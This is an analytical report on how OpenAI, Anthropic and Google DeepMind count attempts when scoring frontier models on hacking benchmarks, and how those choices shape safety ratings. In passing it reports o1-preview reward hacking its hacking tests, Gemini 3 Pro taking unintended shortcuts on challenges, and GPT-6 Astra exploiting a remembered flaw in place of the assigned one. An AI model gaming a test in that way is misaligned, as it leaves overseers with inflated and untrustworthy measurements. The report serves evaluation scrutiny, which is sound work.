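Between August 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI raised its attempts per hacking challenge from 10 to 12, then used three different counts in one system card, and finally replaced most of its hacking tests. OpenAI uses the scores in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards it needs. When the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was published, the framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI could release only those that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* was the first under the framework's second version, in which the main question is whether a model has reached High or Critical.

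### From ten attempts to 12

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. The model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI's wording implies that one success was enough to count a challenge as solved, but it didn't explain why it chose ten attempts. Four months later, o1 got 12 attempts of up to 60 rounds each, and OpenAI again didn't explain its choice.

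| Level of challenge | GPT-4o (10 attempts) | o1-preview (12 attempts) | o1 (12 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 19% | 50% | 46% |
| Collegiate | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 1% | 16% | 13% |

The two extra attempts explain very little of the rise from GPT-4o to o1. Going from 10 independent attempts to 12 can increase the expected share of solved challenges by at most a fifth, which would have raised GPT-4o's score on the professional level from 1% to 1.2%. Doubling the rounds per attempt could have mattered more, since a model could use up to 720 rounds on one challenge instead of 300. The set of challenges also changed. OpenAI added a miscellaneous category and described the o1 set as "over a hundred" challenges.

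The newer o1 did worse than o1-preview at every level, which OpenAI attributed largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. OpenAI also noted that an updated method had shifted the results slightly from those in its September 2024 card, so the two sets of o1-preview scores are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI had seen o1-preview "reward hack" on its hacking tasks, meaning that the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task as intended. OpenAI did not see this with o1. Like any false pass, a reward hack inflates a score more when one success in 12 attempts is enough to pass a task.

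OpenAI rated o1 Low risk for cybersecurity. The model scored best on the high-school challenges, but OpenAI had allowed easy exercises in that set and did not use it to assess risk.

### Three counts in the GPT-5.2 card

By December 2025, OpenAI had linked its hacking tests to how severe attacks happen. It found that each past incident it reviewed had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It tested GPT-5.2 in three ways, each with its own rule for counting attempts.

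The first test used capture-the-flag challenges, now mainly at the professional level because models had improved so much on the easier ones. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. It did not explain why it chose 12, which may have carried over from o1.

The second was CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 challenges. The model had a general description of its goal but no source code or description of the flaw, so it had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI reported pass@1 because its own experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward and it wanted to know whether the model could find them consistently.

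According to OpenAI, consistency matters to an attacker because it makes attacks cheaper and harder to detect. A model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts needs ten on average for each break-in, and the attacker pays for all of them. Some defensive systems look for large numbers of attempts to find or exploit flaws, so a model that needs fewer tries is more likely to go unnoticed.

The third test was the cyber range, with nine scenarios in which the model had to plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. A model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. GPT-5.2 passed six scenarios, and the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, passed seven. The results table gives only "pass" or "fail", so a scenario that a model completed once looks the same as one it completed 16 times. OpenAI did not say why it chose 16 trials or why one success was enough.

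These rules can produce very different scores for the same ability. A model with a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every task would score about 72% on the capture-the-flag challenges, 10% on CVE-Bench and 81% on the cyber range. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the model was good at attacking networks and bad at attacking websites.

OpenAI's argument for pass@1 also applies to the cyber range, perhaps more strongly, because an intruder who fails 15 times inside a company's network risks being caught before the sixteenth try. OpenAI acknowledges that its range has no defences or monitoring that could disrupt the model. Allowing 16 attempts is a useful test of whether the model can find a complete route through an undefended network, but it leaves out the risk of detection that OpenAI used to justify a single attempt on CVE-Bench.

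One argument for the generous count is that OpenAI's results are only lower bounds, so allowing 16 trials partly compensates for imperfect elicitation. OpenAI did not make this argument for either the range or the capture-the-flag tests, though, and it would apply to CVE-Bench too.

The choice of pass@1 influences the safety rating because OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as necessary, though not sufficient, for a High rating. A weak result on any one test can keep a model below High, and pass@1 is the hardest of the three counting methods to do well on. It is a good measure of whether an attacker could rely on the model, but it is also the most likely of the three to miss a dangerous ability.

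Pass@1 also doesn't fully measure consistency. A model could score 50% by always exploiting the same half of the flaws and never the rest, or by exploiting every flaw half of the time. The first model would be more dependable for an attacker who knew which flaws it could exploit.

On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored eight percentage points above GPT-5.1 Thinking and 11 below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gaps of about three and four of the benchmark's 34 challenges. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue working across several context windows. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. All three models were scored on pass@1, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could keep a single attempt going for longer.

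### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models' capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Both are probably pass@12 scores. The GPT-5.2 card, also published in December, uses pass@12 and compares the result with those of OpenAI's earlier models, and that comparison would make little sense if OpenAI had counted their attempts differently.

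If so, a larger k did not cause the increase. Longer attempts may have contributed, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could keep working after filling one context window. That is a real improvement in capability, but it means 12 attempts in November could involve much more work than 12 in August.

The increase is also weak evidence of reliability. If GPT-5 never solved a challenge and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved it in two of 16 runs, that would add 95% of a challenge to the newer model's total, even though it failed 14 of the 16 runs. GPT-5.2 performed strongly on the same kind of test a month later, and OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold.

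### Harder challenges and a missing count

OpenAI began applying safeguards for High cyber capability with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model to have them. By July, the old capture-the-flag challenges had become so easy that they no longer showed differences between successive models.

For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI put together a new set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, scored 96.7%. Because OpenAI selected the challenges for their difficulty, this score does not continue the series that ran from 27% to 76%.

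The text accompanying the score does not include the number of attempts, and arithmetic only narrows down the possibilities. Solving 61 of 63 challenges would give 96.8% and solving 60 would give 95.2%, so the 96.7% score is not the share of challenges solved at least once, unless some were dropped (58 of 60 is 96.7%). It could be a pass@12 estimated from 16 runs per challenge if, for example, Sol solved 60 challenges at least five times each, one challenge twice and two never. It could also be a pass@1, with 975 successes in 1,008 runs.

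A pass@1 of 96.7% would mean that Sol almost never failed, while a pass@12 of 96.7% could come from a model that failed more often than it succeeded on most of the challenges. All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's High threshold on this test, so the missing attempt count affects how to read a score that OpenAI used in its rating.

In the same card, OpenAI describes CVE-Bench more clearly than before. It now calls the score "pass@1 over 3 rollouts", which gives the number of runs behind the average, and repeats its reasons for measuring consistency.

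OpenAI used a different kind of test, VulnLMP, to decide whether Sol had reached Critical, the highest level. The model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, following many lines of investigation in parallel. It found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit. Such a test has no natural value of k, because a campaign contains many attempts and the results of some inform others. The useful figures would be the number of campaigns and the computing power spent on each, but OpenAI described the computing power only as high.

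### Pooling five attempts on ExploitBench

OpenAI retired both the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, because models had saturated them. Whether a test is saturated depends partly on how its attempts are counted. Models that all score nearly 100% on a set of challenges with 12 tries may still score differently with a single try. Switching to single tries would not have helped with CVE-Bench, which already used pass@1.

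ExploitBench, which OpenAI had run on GPT-5.6 for information only, was one of the replacements. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

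The model makes five attempts at each flaw, and the score counts every flag earned in any of them. Suppose there are 16 flags, and one attempt earns flags 1 to 6, another earns flags 4 to 9, and the other three earn nothing. The pooled score is nine flags out of 16, or 56%, while the best single attempt scores 37.5% and the average attempt scores 15%. Pooling is more generous than best-of-5 because it can combine partial successes from different attempts.

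OpenAI changed the rule slightly between July and September. An attempt that achieved arbitrary code execution but earned only 12 flags would have scored 75% under the July rule if the other attempts added nothing, and 100% under the September rule. OpenAI said the new rule was closer to the one used on the benchmark's public leaderboard and, together with updated test software, raised scores slightly. The limit of five attempts also comes from the benchmark's rules, and OpenAI gave no separate argument for it.

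OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score means that Astra achieved arbitrary code execution at least once in five attempts on each of the 41 flaws, so anywhere from 41 to all 205 of its attempts could have succeeded. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the new benchmark was already saturated.

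OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the old flaws in its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from the following year and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

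Prior exposure is only one possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39.0%. The newer test measures how often a model achieves arbitrary code execution, with no credit for partial progress, and OpenAI warned that some of the test's 20 flaws may not allow it. The published scores also look like averages over repeated runs. OpenAI did not state the number of attempts, but with ten at each flaw, 39.0% would be 78 successes in 200 and 5.5% would be 11. If so, the newer benchmark reports the average result across attempts, whereas the older one counts the best of five.

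Sol's 5.5% also reflects the benchmark's limit of 300 turns per run. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's score in the main table but only about three and a half times the one in the footnote. OpenAI said that customers using the model at its highest effort would not face the 300-turn limit. That is a good reason to prefer the higher figure, but the main table keeps the lower one.

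### Tokens instead of tries on ExploitGym

ExploitGym has 869 challenges based on flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to build a working exploit from it. It gets credit only if it retrieves a flag from a remote machine and a second AI model confirms that it used the intended flaw.

OpenAI plots the success rate against output tokens, the amount of text the model writes. Readers can therefore compare two models at the same number of tokens, which attempt counts alone do not allow, and see whether more tokens would still help. The curve does not show whether an attacker would do better to use those tokens for one long run or several short ones.

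In July, OpenAI drew the curve under time limits of two and six hours. In September, it removed the time limits and kept only a token limit. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it wanted to better measure the models' full cyber capabilities, and that Astra and Sol work fast enough for the change to make little difference. Astra reached 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

The post's tables show the highest score at any reasoning effort, which is another way of picking the best of several results. With 869 challenges, chance alone would not raise the maximum by much. However, the score applies to a user who has already found the best setting.

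Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model OpenAI released to verified defenders in June, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, three points below Astra. But by September OpenAI was using an updated version of the benchmark that kept the test environment offline and prevented models from installing extra software, so a gap this small is weak evidence that Astra is better at the task.

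OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, another new test, in which models work out what a program does without its source code. For Sandbox Bench, an internal test, it reported that Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one, but not how many tries they had.

Alongside these benchmarks, OpenAI used expert-supervised tests on real software to assess whether Astra had reached Critical. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the task. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many such runs it had started, so these results prove that Astra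 can carry out such attacks but don't give a success rate.

### The GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity.

The hacking tests now fall into two groups, evaluations that inform the Critical assessment and "additional informational assessments". The September card had divided them into automated benchmarks, expert-led tests and outside evaluations, which did not show how much each test mattered to the rating. The July card had separated tests for High, tests for Critical and tests for information only. In November, OpenAI kept a group of tests for High in biology but not in cybersecurity, where both models were already past that level.

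The grouping helps anyone checking attempt counts, because a generous or unstated count matters more on a test that informs the rating than on one included for information.

### Which choices OpenAI explained

| Card | Test | How attempts count | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Capture-the-flag | Any success in 10 | None |
| o1 (December 2024) | Capture-the-flag | Any success in 12 | None |
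| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Capture-the-flag | Pass@12 from 16 runs | None |
| GPT-5.2 | CVE-Bench | Pass@1 | Consistency affects cost and detection |
| GPT-5.2 | Cyber range | Any success in 16 | None |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | New capture-the-flag set | Not stated | None |
| GPT-5.6 | CVE-Bench | Pass@1 over three runs | Same as for GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ExploitBench | Flags pooled over five attempts | Follows the benchmark's own scoring |
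| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | Success rate by output tokens | Time limit removed to show full capability |

OpenAI explained its strict count on CVE-Bench much more fully than any of its generous counts. Yet it had justified pass@128 on coding problems by arguing that someone can test every solution before submitting one, and that argument applies equally to capture-the-flag challenges. It would justify counting any success, but would not explain why 12 tries are better than five or 50.

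OpenAI followed ExploitBench's own rules, which makes its results easier to compare with other companies', but those rules may not suit a decision about safeguards. Pooling flags from separate attempts is a reasonable way to find out which techniques a model can carry out, but an attacker needs them all to work together in a single attempt.

OpenAI's reasons for a threshold do not always match the way it counts attempts. In one biology test in the GPT-5.6 card, the model must pick out the one protein in five that binds to a target. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 30%, arguing that errors build up over a project with many steps, so each step needs a fairly high success rate. That argument concerns the success rate of single tries, but OpenAI reported pass@4. A model with about an 8.5% chance of answering each question correctly in a single try would reach 30% on pass@4.

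## Reading Anthropic's system cards, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic counted attempts generously at first and more strictly later. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) treated a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. In May 2025, it gave its models 30 tries at each hacking challenge. From November 2025, it based its main scores for public hacking benchmarks on single tries.

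### One success in ten tries

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. A model could reach the third level, ASL-3, by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse. It could also reach it by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks.

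An appendix listed five placeholder tasks, each expected to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and another was to add a feature to open-source web software. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

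The rule in the appendix is much easier to meet than the average over all tries that "aggregate success rate" suggests. With five tasks and ten tries each, an average of 50% requires 25 successes in 50 runs. The appendix rule requires only three successes on three different tasks, which is an average of 6%. Both wordings come from the same 2023 document, so the stricter-sounding one is not a later revision.

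Anthropic explained its count, whereas OpenAI gave no reason for allowing GPT-4o ten attempts. Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve a model that passed a task 10% of the time until it passed much more often. This argument is about elicitation, and it would hold even if an attacker got only one try. It also fits the policy's definition of ASL-3, which covered anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training. But Anthropic offered no data on how often such improvements succeed.

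One success in ten tries is also a noisy measure of a 10% success rate. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of passing a given task and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five tasks. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try has about a one-in-three chance of meeting that threshold.

In its Claude 3 model card, Anthropic described the rule as passing half of the tasks with "at least 10% pass rate". *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of company policies with government guidance, objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

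### The dispute over the threshold

Anthropic's May 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus applied the same rule but called it a "yellow line", a warning that comes before the "red line" of real danger. An outside critic objected that the 2023 policy had made the rule part of the definition of ASL-3. On that reading, any model that met the rule needed ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic could not turn it into a warning without formally amending the policy.

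An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in terminology. Inside the company, "yellow line" meant the score above which staff could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and at that point the next level's safeguards should apply.

The policy's wording partly supports each side. The main text says "defined by", while the appendix calls the tests warning signs and says the 50% threshold provides a safety buffer. Another reader pointed out that the five tasks were only placeholders, so the definition could refer to tasks of that general kind, and one particular set of five could serve as a warning test. The critic withdrew the charge in October 2024, agreeing that the policy was ambiguous. Claude 3 Opus had not met the threshold, so the dispute did not affect its release.

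The argument was about what should happen when a model met the threshold, which also affects whether one success in ten tries is a sensible count. The count is reasonable as a warning sign, because a false alarm only leads to a closer look, but using it as a definition would put a model that fails 94% of its runs in the same category as one that never fails.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which version 3.4 (2026) dates to October 2024, replaced the 50% rule with a description in words, such as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Benchmark scores below certain thresholds could still help rule that ability out, but according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those thresholds by November 2025.

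On one set of research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the limit of 0.6. Many of the card's dangerous capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, and that selection alone could explain such a small margin. On a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot, Anthropic reported highest scores of 19.48 and 19.16 on two variants. The median scores also exceeded the limit of 12, so the result did not depend on one lucky run. For its final judgement, Anthropic also drew on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher.

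### Thirty tries at each hacking challenge

For Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported "success on pass@30 trials". The scores are whole numbers of challenges, which is consistent with counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 runs succeeded. The table adds up the results for five kinds of capture-the-flag challenge: web applications, cryptography, insecure servers, reverse engineering and networks.

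| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 1.5 hours for a person) | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| Medium (1.5 to 4 hours) | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Hard (well over 4 hours) | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **58** | **31** | **25** |

Each model solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40. The tie is little help in judging which model is more dependable. A model with a 5% chance of success per run has a 79% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 30 runs, so one model could have succeeded on nearly every run where the other succeeded once or twice.

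Anthropic used 30 tries for every kind of challenge, although its explanations of why each kind matters suggest different counts. An attacker can test attacks on web applications locally, and failure has few consequences, so even a moderate success rate would help. Attacks on remote servers probably require consistent success, because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. On network challenges, a high score over many tries might not help novices, who need the model to do everything by itself, but it could still help experts.

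Anthropic described the purpose of the server challenges as ruling out danger. Counting a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds makes sense for that purpose, because a model that fails all 30 cannot solve the challenge consistently. But Opus 4 solved five of the nine server challenges, and this count does not show how consistently it solved them.

Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so no single score determined which safeguards a model needed. Anthropic judged from the results as a whole that neither model had hacking abilities that posed a catastrophic risk.

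### The switch to single tries

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic repeated the sentence about pass@30 but gave the Cybench result as an average pass@1, without explaining the change. Opus 4.5 scored 0.82 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.6.

The two cards report Cybench scores of 56% for Opus 4 (22 of 39) and 82% for Opus 4.5, an apparent gain of 26 points. The real gain was probably larger. Opus 4 never solved 17 of the challenges, so its average over single tries was at most 56%, and lower unless it solved the other 22 on every run. The comparison between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is even more misleading. The score appears to rise from 56% to 60%, but 56% is the most that Sonnet 4 could have scored on single tries.

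Neither card gives both counts for Cybench in its text, so the change in pass@30 is also unknown. Opus 4.5 must have solved at least 82%, and possibly all, of its challenges at least once.

Parts of the Opus 4.5 card also appear to come from the earlier one. Both cards report the first unassisted solution of a network challenge by a Claude model, which can be true of only one. The newer card's text describes 15 web and 22 cryptography challenges, while its chart captions give totals of 13 and 18. The sentence about pass@30 may also be left over from the earlier card, so the charts of solved challenges may no longer reflect 30 tries.

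### A perfect score on Cybench

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, solved every Cybench challenge it was given in all ten trials per challenge. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges, leaving out the rest because of infrastructure constraints. The three comparison models had 30 trials per challenge.

| Model | Challenges run | Trials at each | Score |
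|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 39 | 30 | 56% solved at least once |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | at most 39 | probably 30 | 82% of single tries |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 35 | 10 | 100% of single tries |

The unequal number of trials does not favour either side, because the expected value of pass@1 is the same with ten trials as with 30. If Anthropic had still counted any success as a pass, the older models would have had an advantage, because they had three times as many chances.

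Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its Cybench runs, so its pass@1, pass@10 and pass^10 are all 100%. Counting attempts more strictly could not have made Cybench useful for comparing Mythos Preview with later models. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark no longer gave enough information about the best models.

Anthropic also warned that its new Cybench scores might not match those in earlier cards, because it had found that the grading software marked some successful submissions as wrong. The effect of such errors depends on how attempts are counted. If a grader rejects one correct answer in five at random, a model that solves a challenge on 80% of its runs will appear to solve it on 64%, but it will almost certainly still pass if it needs only one success in 30 tries. If the grader has the wrong flag on file, the model will fail no matter how many tries it gets.

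Errors of this kind make models look less capable than they are, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making them look more capable. Anthropic did not say how many results it had corrected or which cards they appeared in. The corrected scores in the Mythos Preview card are therefore safer to use for comparisons with older models than the 82% published in November.

### Ten tries at 35 tasks or one try at 1,507

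CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview one try at each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks and reported a pass@1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The Cybench and CyberGym results are both pass@1 scores, but they support different conclusions. The 350 successes on Cybench, ten on each of 35 challenges, put Mythos Preview's average failure rate on those challenges below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. The evidence for any single challenge is much weaker, because a model with a 74% chance of solving it would still succeed on all ten tries about 5% of the time. The result is also a limited guide to new challenges. If Mythos Preview always failed 8% of challenges of this kind, a random set of 35 would still include none of those about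 one time in 20.

To compare the two designs when the score is not perfect, suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on four-fifths of all tasks and a 35% chance on the rest, for an average of 83%. The standard error depends on whether the tester wants to estimate the model's success rate on the tasks tested or on all tasks like them.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, all similar tasks |
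|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tasks, 1 try each | 35 | 4.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 35 tasks, 10 tries each | 350 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 350 tasks, 1 try each | 350 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,507 tasks, 1 try each | 1,507 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

Spreading the same 350 runs over 350 tasks instead of 35 more than halves the uncertainty about performance on similar tasks. Trying each of the 35 tasks 30 times instead of ten would reduce it only from 4.3 points to 4.2.

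By this calculation, Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym is about ten times its standard error. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger, since flaws in the same piece of software can be similar.

As with CVE-Bench, however, the average does not show how the successes are distributed across tasks. If any success in ten tries counted, a model that always solved the same 83% of the tasks and never solved the others would still score 83%, but one with an 83% chance on every task would score almost 100%. Pass@10 therefore can't be calculated from Anthropic's CyberGym results, but ten tries at each Cybench challenge are enough to calculate every score from pass@1 to pass@10.

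### Mythos 5 and the end of Cybench

In June 2026, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and dropped Cybench as saturated.

Anthropic kept the single-try rule for CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, Mythos Preview 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.1%. The gap between the two Mythos models is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, or roughly half its standard error, and Anthropic called their results comparable.

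The definition of success made more difference than that gap. Mythos 5 crashed the target software on 99.4% of the tasks, counting crashes caused by flaws other than the one the task described. An attacker may not care which flaw causes the crash, but a crash alone is far from a working attack.

For ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser-engine flaws that OpenAI also uses, Anthropic published two scores. The first is the average number of flags, out of 16, that a model earned per trial. The second is the share of flags that the model earned at least once across three trials at each flaw. Some models had five trials at each flaw and others had three, so Anthropic picked three of the five at random to keep the extra trials from raising the second score.

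| Model | Trials at each flaw | Average flags in one trial | As a share of 16 | Pooled over three trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 10.75 | 67% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 9.90 | 62% | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5.56 | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 4.44 | 28% | 34% |

The models rank in the same order on both counts, and pooling adds about 5 to 11 points. Having both columns lets a reader see that Mythos 5 achieves most of its pooled score in a typical trial.

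The pooled scores are still not comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI published 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to Mythos 5's 78%, but it pooled five attempts and gave full marks for any attempt that could run arbitrary code. Mythos 5 would probably have scored higher under those rules.

Anthropic also tested how much stopping early lowers a model's score. In one version of ExploitBench, each trial was a single uninterrupted run of up to 300 turns. In the other, whenever the model stopped before the limit without full success, the software prompted it to continue in the same conversation. Both versions count as one trial. The prompts raised Mythos 5's average only slightly, from 10.44 flags to 10.75, and the table shows the higher figure.

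These scores do not describe what a member of the public could do with Fable 5, because its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after 27 turns on average. On most of Fable 5's interfaces, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic did not report the number of tries for some tests. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software through about 830 entry points. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 caused at least a memory crash on 80.0% of the targets and Mythos Preview on 76.7%, but not how many tries either model had at each target. If the two models had different numbers of tries, that difference could easily explain the 3.3-point gap.

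Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, a newer test, Mythos Preview earned more than twice as many flags per trial as GPT-5.5.

In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic left CyberGym out of the hacking tests. It kept ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and a Firefox test scored by the share of successful trials, and added ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses.

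## Reading Google DeepMind's reports and outside testers' results

Google DeepMind has counted hacking attempts more generously than OpenAI or Anthropic. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), each challenge got between 10 and 200 attempts and counted as solved if any one succeeded. Two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, also publish average success rates, so their results show how far an average can differ from a count of tasks solved at least once.

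### One success in up to 200 attempts

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has an alert threshold set below it. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a model below the alert threshold is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests.

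The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three sets of capture-the-flag challenges and a "key skills" benchmark as the hacking tests for Gemini 2.5. By November 2025, Google DeepMind had retired the capture-the-flag sets because they added little to the key skills benchmark. The key skills benchmark has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. The last column of this table shows how often a model would solve a challenge if each attempt had a 1% chance of success.

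| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% |

Google DeepMind said it gave newer models more attempts to get a better signal on difficult tasks where success is unlikely. OpenAI never gave a reason for setting k at 12. But Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the table, fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash. It also listed "increased attempt budgets" among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages over earlier generations, but that is true only compared with the 2.0 models and Deep Think.

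Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools, including web search, and more steps per attempt than the 40 allowed for older models, though Google DeepMind did not give the new limit. It acknowledged that the results were not strictly comparable and said it cared more about measuring the newest models accurately, since older ones are further from the critical levels.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. A larger k cannot explain its lead over 2.5 Pro and Flash, although the extra steps and tools may explain some of it. On two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and counted both as solved. With 75 attempts, a model that finds a shortcut in 2% of its runs has a 78% chance of finding one at least once.

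The result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. To assess the critical level, Google DeepMind also looked at preliminary results from 13 harder challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. The model solved none of them. If it had 75 attempts at each, its success rate on any one challenge is below about 3.9%, with 95% confidence.

The count of 11 solved challenges is a much weaker guide to reliability. With 75 attempts per challenge, Gemini 3 Pro could have succeeded in as few as 11 of its 900 runs or as many as 825. Google DeepMind says these tests are meant to inform its estimate of how much, on average, a model would reduce attackers' costs, so the difference matters a great deal. Google DeepMind had published both counts for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%) and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (16%).

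*Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, notes that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Both models therefore fall into the same category, even if one attacks more reliably than the other.

### The best of 16 research runs

Google DeepMind measured skill at AI research with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems. It left out the other two because they required internet access. Following METR's method, it ran each task 24 times for two hours per run, then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and took the highest score in each draw. If the same run can be picked more than once in a draw, as in an ordinary bootstrap, the best of the 24 runs appears in only about half of the draws, which limits the influence of one lucky run.

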